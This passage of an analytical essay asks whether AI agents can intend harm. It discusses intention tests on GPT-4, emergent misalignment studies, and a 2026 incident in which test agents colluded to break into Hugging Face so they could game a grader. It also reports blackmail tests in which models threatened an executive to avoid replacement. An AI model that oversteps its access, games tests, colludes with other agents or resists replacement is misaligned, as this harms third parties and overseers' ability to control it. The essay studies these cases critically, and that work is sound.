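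Their argument applies equally to unfriendly goals. If the file had contained a sentence stating that the agent wanted to ruin a neighbour's party, the agent would presumably have planned that just as carefully, and under the same theories it would have intended to do so. A sceptic could object that the sentence is more like a note on an actor's character than a desire, because someone else wrote it and built the program to consult it.

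Chatbots have no explicit list of desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have stable goals. The case for stable goals is stronger for coding agents, because they break a task into parts, write a plan and revise it when a test fails. However, their goals come from a user's instructions, each session usually starts afresh, and their training may have given them only shallow habits that depend on the wording of a request.

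Two of these doubts matter little for deliberate harm. An agent can intend harm even when its goal comes from someone else, as a hired killer intends the death his client wants. The desire also doesn't have to last. The backstage worker's desire for his colleague to panic needs to last only a minute or so, and an agent that exists for a single session could want something for that long.

The instability of models' behaviour is a more serious problem. Murray Shanahan and others point out that a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps all of a model's behaviour serves one steady goal, such as pleasing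 the user. If the second reply is right, a model that helps a user hurt someone could be harming that person as a means of pleasing the user.

Goldstein was unsure in late 2025 whether current models had beliefs and desires of their own, according to HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025). *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on how reliably a system adapts its behaviour to reach coherent goals in many situations. It finds the evidence about current models inconclusive.

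### Testing a model's intentions

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test of intention on OpenAI's GPT-4. The test checks whether an agent acts differently once an outcome is certain. In one case, a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to make him seek help.

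In another case, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had mentioned a banana and kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first, so it intended to make the user say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

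GPT-4's response to a dangerous request was harder to interpret. It translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it changed its behaviour once it was certain that he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

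A general difficulty in testing models for harmful intentions is that developers train them to react to any mention of danger. Telling a model that a harm is already certain may therefore change its answer even if it was never aiming at the harm. Researchers would need to make the outcome certain without drawing attention to the danger.

Ward and colleagues also discuss an older system that learned to play a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the system, it still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its goal. A system trained with coins in many places did pursue them. Developers can therefore reward one thing and produce a system that aims at another, which is a reason not to infer what a system wants from its developers' intentions.

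### Playing a part

Shanahan and his co-authors proposed in 2023 that chatbots are best understood as playing roles. On this view, a model that threatens someone may be producing what a threatening character would say, without wanting anything from the victim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a more formal version, the Persona Selection Model of Marks and others. It holds that a model always selects the character that best fits the context, because it first learned to write as the author of whatever text it was given. The blackmail tests, in which the model learns of a secret affair and of its own coming replacement, would suit a ruthless character.

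An actor who plays a poisoner does not want anyone dead. A model may also be only playing a role, but if it can send emails and run programs, it can do real damage. To find out whether it intends the damage, researchers could check whether its behavior depends on the story or on what actually happens. If someone knocks over the poisoned glass during a play, the actor playing the victim can collapse anyway, whereas a real poisoner would have to pour another. Similarly, a model that is only acting out sabotage should stop once there is a convincing report that it has broken something, while one that aims at sabotage should check whether the thing is really broken and try again if it isn't.

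The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and argues that the characters models produce exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. It rejects the view, which it attributes to Jonathan Birch, that these characters are illusions. One reason it gives is that nobody could feasibly predict a conversation from the underlying computation alone, but people can make predictions by treating the character as having a mind. If characters do have intentions, one might intend to hurt someone even if the model that produces it has no such intention in other conversations. But usefulness for prediction is weak evidence that a mind exists, since viewers also predict what a film character will do by considering what he wants.

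In *Artificial Intelligence and Mindful Joy*, Andrew Fiala argues that AI cannot be malicious because it cannot love or hate and "cannot care about anything at all". He compares it to guns and atomic bombs, which people can use wickedly but which are not wicked themselves, and writes that humans will be to blame if AI goes rogue.

He may be right about malice if malice requires feeling, but an agent can aim at harm without any feeling towards the victim. The comparison with guns is also weak, because when one route to a goal is blocked, some AI agents do something very similar to looking for another, and guns do not. Even if the developers deserve all the blame for what an agent does, that doesn't settle what the agent was trying to do.

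### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had assigned each agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof, but some of these exercises were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

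Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the harm as the company understood it a few days later, before it knew where the agents came from. The intruders had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that some agents had also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

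The agents' main aim was apparently to get a passing score. Many had already found the hidden data by cheating, but they thought a grader would check how they had found it. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and this was the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 expressed a wish to help other agents. These numbers are rough because METR had another AI system classify the motives and did not have time to check its work carefully.

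OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Under both explanations, the attack was an attempt to cheat on a test. It was also pointless, because the grader OpenAI actually used never checked how the agents had found the data.

Many of the agents recognised that they had no permission for the attack, so it was not an accident. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. A different agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

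The agents do not seem to have had harming Hugging Face as their goal either. They would presumably have left the company alone if the grader's code had been public. One agent could have deleted or restarted the company's machines but held back for ethical reasons, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another agent, which had coordinated much of the cheating, seemed to lose interest when the attack turned up nothing useful, which would not have been a reason to stop if it had wanted to hurt the company. But it may have run out of time.

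To decide whether the harm was a means or a side effect, we have to separate the break-in from its consequences. The table applies Ward and colleagues' test to each.

| Suppose this were certain anyway | Would most of the agents still have had a reason to attack? | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| They know how the grader works | No | An aim of the attack |
| They can read Hugging Face's private data | No | A means |
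| Hugging Face has to rebuild its machines | Yes | A side effect |

The cost of rebuilding was therefore a side effect. The loss of privacy is harder to classify. A burglar who reads a diary to find a safe's combination needs to read it, but he doesn't need the owner to mind. He could say that he intended only to get the combination, which raises the problem of closeness again. On Warren Quinn's proposal, the test is whether the agents deliberately involved the company in something to further their own purpose, which they clearly did. If losing control of private data is itself a harm, they seem to have harmed Hugging Face deliberately, as a means, though without malice.

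This conclusion depends on taking the agents' reasoning largely at face value. METR warns that its AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying and may have described the agents' behavior too favorably. But the agents' actions also fit the conclusion. They spent days searching for information about the grader, and there is little sign that they damaged anything for its own sake.

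The agents seldom stopped because of ethical doubts. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under what it considered false pretences. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so. The agents were much more considerate towards one another, and some ruined their own chances in experiments that would help the rest. Their behaviour towards Hugging Face looks more like indifference than hostility.

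The agents' training may explain some of this. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. The company also thinks the agents' unauthorised messages came from training them to work together on other tasks. A system that had learned to pursue a score and help its peers could behave in these ways without having a villainous character.

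### Emergent misalignment

Training can also make a model hostile in situations unrelated to a score. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to a broader set of 48.

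When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the models were learning something about the kind of author who would write such code. Someone who hides a security flaw in a customer's program may be willing to hurt people in other ways, while a teacher who writes one for a class probably isn't.

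Other bad training data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, has the same effect. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, on an even more trivial case, in which a model made racist remarks and talked about killing humans after someone told it that the capital of Germany was Paris. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) finds that training a model against its beliefs can make it misaligned, which may help explain this.

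Misalignment may spread from one subject to others because models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment limited to one subject, as Soligo and others have argued. *Knowingly Wrong* describes their earlier finding that models trained on different kinds of bad data changed internally in nearly the same way.

A related explanation is that the harmful training brings out a character the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this on a medium-sized Qwen model. It identified a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent such a character before the harmful training began. Blocking these patterns during the training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the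 patterns cause the behaviour, at least in that model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced similar patterns to their likely origins. In four models, harmful training strengthened patterns related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened patterns related to safety and to being an assistant. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns responsible, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

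### A wish or an imitated character

All this makes it likely that emergently misaligned models are imitating someone. But a disposition that starts as imitation may still be real. For example, a boy who starts hitting other children because he admires a film villain may really want to hurt them.

The imitation is also uneven. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. The second group could be imitating the many people who do harm and think well of themselves. But it is equally possible that the training changed these models' behavior without changing their self-descriptions, and that the two don't come from a single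 character.

A 6% rate is also low for a model that wants to hurt people. The training may have made a malicious character somewhat more likely to appear in any one answer, which is a simpler explanation than a wish to hurt people that the model conceals most of the time.

These results can't show whether the models want anyone to suffer, because most of them concern answers to questions. A model that gives dangerous advice once might want the user to get hurt, or it might only be writing what a villain would say. Researchers could test which is true by giving the model a longer task in which its first attempt to hurt a simulated person fails. A model that wanted the person to suffer should try something else and stop once the suffering is certain. A model that only sounds like a villain might announce its success and move on, or keep making threats after they have become pointless.

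### How training could favour spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers how an AI system might come to want others to do badly as an end in itself. One possible cause is training that rewards a system for doing better than others rather than for doing well.

Suppose two AI agents trade on the same market. If both trade honestly, each makes a profit of 5. One can sabotage the other, which would reduce its own profit to 4 and its rival's to 2.

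| What the agent does | Its profit | Rival's profit | Reward if developers reward profit | Reward if developers reward its lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades honestly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sabotages its rival | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

An agent learns to trade honestly when developers reward it for profit. If they instead reward it for its lead over a rival, it learns to give up profit to make the rival lose money, even if nobody tells it to do so.

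This kind of sabotage benefits an agent less the more rivals it is compared with. If the agent's reward is its own profit minus the average profit of *n* rivals, sabotaging one of them costs the agent 1 and lowers that average by 3/*n*, so its reward changes by 3/*n* − 1. The reward rises by 2 with one rival and by 0.5 with two, stays the same with three, and falls with more.

An agent trained to sabotage a rival might still not be spiteful in the full sense. It may have learned to harm the rival only to raise its own score, in which case it should stop when its score no longer depends on the rival. Or it may have learned to prefer the rival's loss for its own sake. Researchers could test this by moving the agent to a market where only its own profit counts and checking whether it still gives something up to hurt others, as the capuchins did when they spoiled a luckier partner's meal.

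This argument is about what training could do, and none of the evidence from Hugging Face or from emergent misalignment shows that it has happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to want one another to fail, and freely shared what they found. But developers often train systems by having them compete, and the arithmetic is simple enough that developers should check which kind of success they are rewarding.

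### Training models not to harm

If training can worsen a model's general behaviour, it may also be able to improve it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report experiments on older versions of the company's model Claude. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is quite different from facing temptation. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

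Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving the model's scores on that test but not on separate audits. This resembles the CoinRun result, in which a system that had always found the coin in one place learned to run to that place. A model that practises refusing blackmail may learn only what a blackmail test looks like, and not the reasons blackmail is wrong, which it could apply to other cases.

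Jack Lindsey was more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to new situations, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. His warning matters more when the danger is rare, because developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might be tempted to hurt someone.

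Training can also hide a problem without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* describes an experiment on emergent misalignment in which Dubiński and others tried diluting the harmful data, adding harmless training afterwards and using special instructions during training. Each method made the models look normal on general tests, but they still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the harmful data. A model that passes a general test may therefore turn malicious in some contexts.

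The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a different weakness. Many of them could say that what they were doing was wrong, but knowing this evidently didn't stop them. Teaching a model why harm is bad might help if those reasons still influence what it does when they conflict with getting a high score. Kutasov and colleagues' tests provide some evidence that they can, but the tests used fictional dilemmas and older models than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

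### Giving machines something to lose

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that a machine must itself be vulnerable before it can really care about others. Crable compares today's AI to human sociopaths, who can learn to respond to other people's emotions without feeling concern. Developers who train models to sound sympathetic may be producing the same unfeeling responses. Machines also lack the fear for themselves that restrains sociopaths.

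In a 2019 paper, Damasio and Kingson Man outlined an alternative in which engineers would give a machine internal variables that represent its health or integrity, and the machine would try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance, and good actions would steady it. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

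Damasio and Fiala both think that present AI feels nothing. Fiala concludes that AI cannot be malicious, although he grants that it lacks the emotional safeguards that guide people. Damasio wants to give AI those safeguards. James Blair's account of violence partly supports Damasio, because in it other people's distress restrains an attacker by making him feel bad.

However, having something to lose doesn't by itself make anyone kind. Suppose a machine tries to maximise its own condition plus *k* times the condition of others. If *k* is positive, it has a reason to help them; if *k* is zero, it is indifferent to them; and if *k* is negative, it gains when they suffer. Giving the machine a condition to protect doesn't determine *k*. Damasio's design would make *k* positive, but training a machine to maximise its lead over a single rival rewards behaviour that fits a *k* of −1. If alignment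 training often generalises poorly, engineers can't assume that a positive *k* would hold in situations they didn't foresee.

Vulnerability could also give a machine new reasons to hurt people. In the blackmail tests, models threatened an executive who was about to replace them, even though nobody had deliberately given them anything like a fear of death. A machine built to protect its own integrity might have a stronger motive to do the same. Damasio could reply that harming the executive would also upset the machine's balance. The outcome would then depend on whether harming the executive or being replaced disturbed the machine more, and people in danger often put themselves first.

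If the variables gave rise to real feelings, the machine might also become capable of malice that an unfeeling machine could not have. It could resent the person who damaged it and take pleasure in that person's distress. People are vulnerable and most of them feel empathy, yet some enjoy one another's misfortunes. If the variables are only numbers that the machine tries to keep within certain limits, this danger is smaller, but then it is unclear why they would do more than an ordinary reward to make the machine care about anyone.
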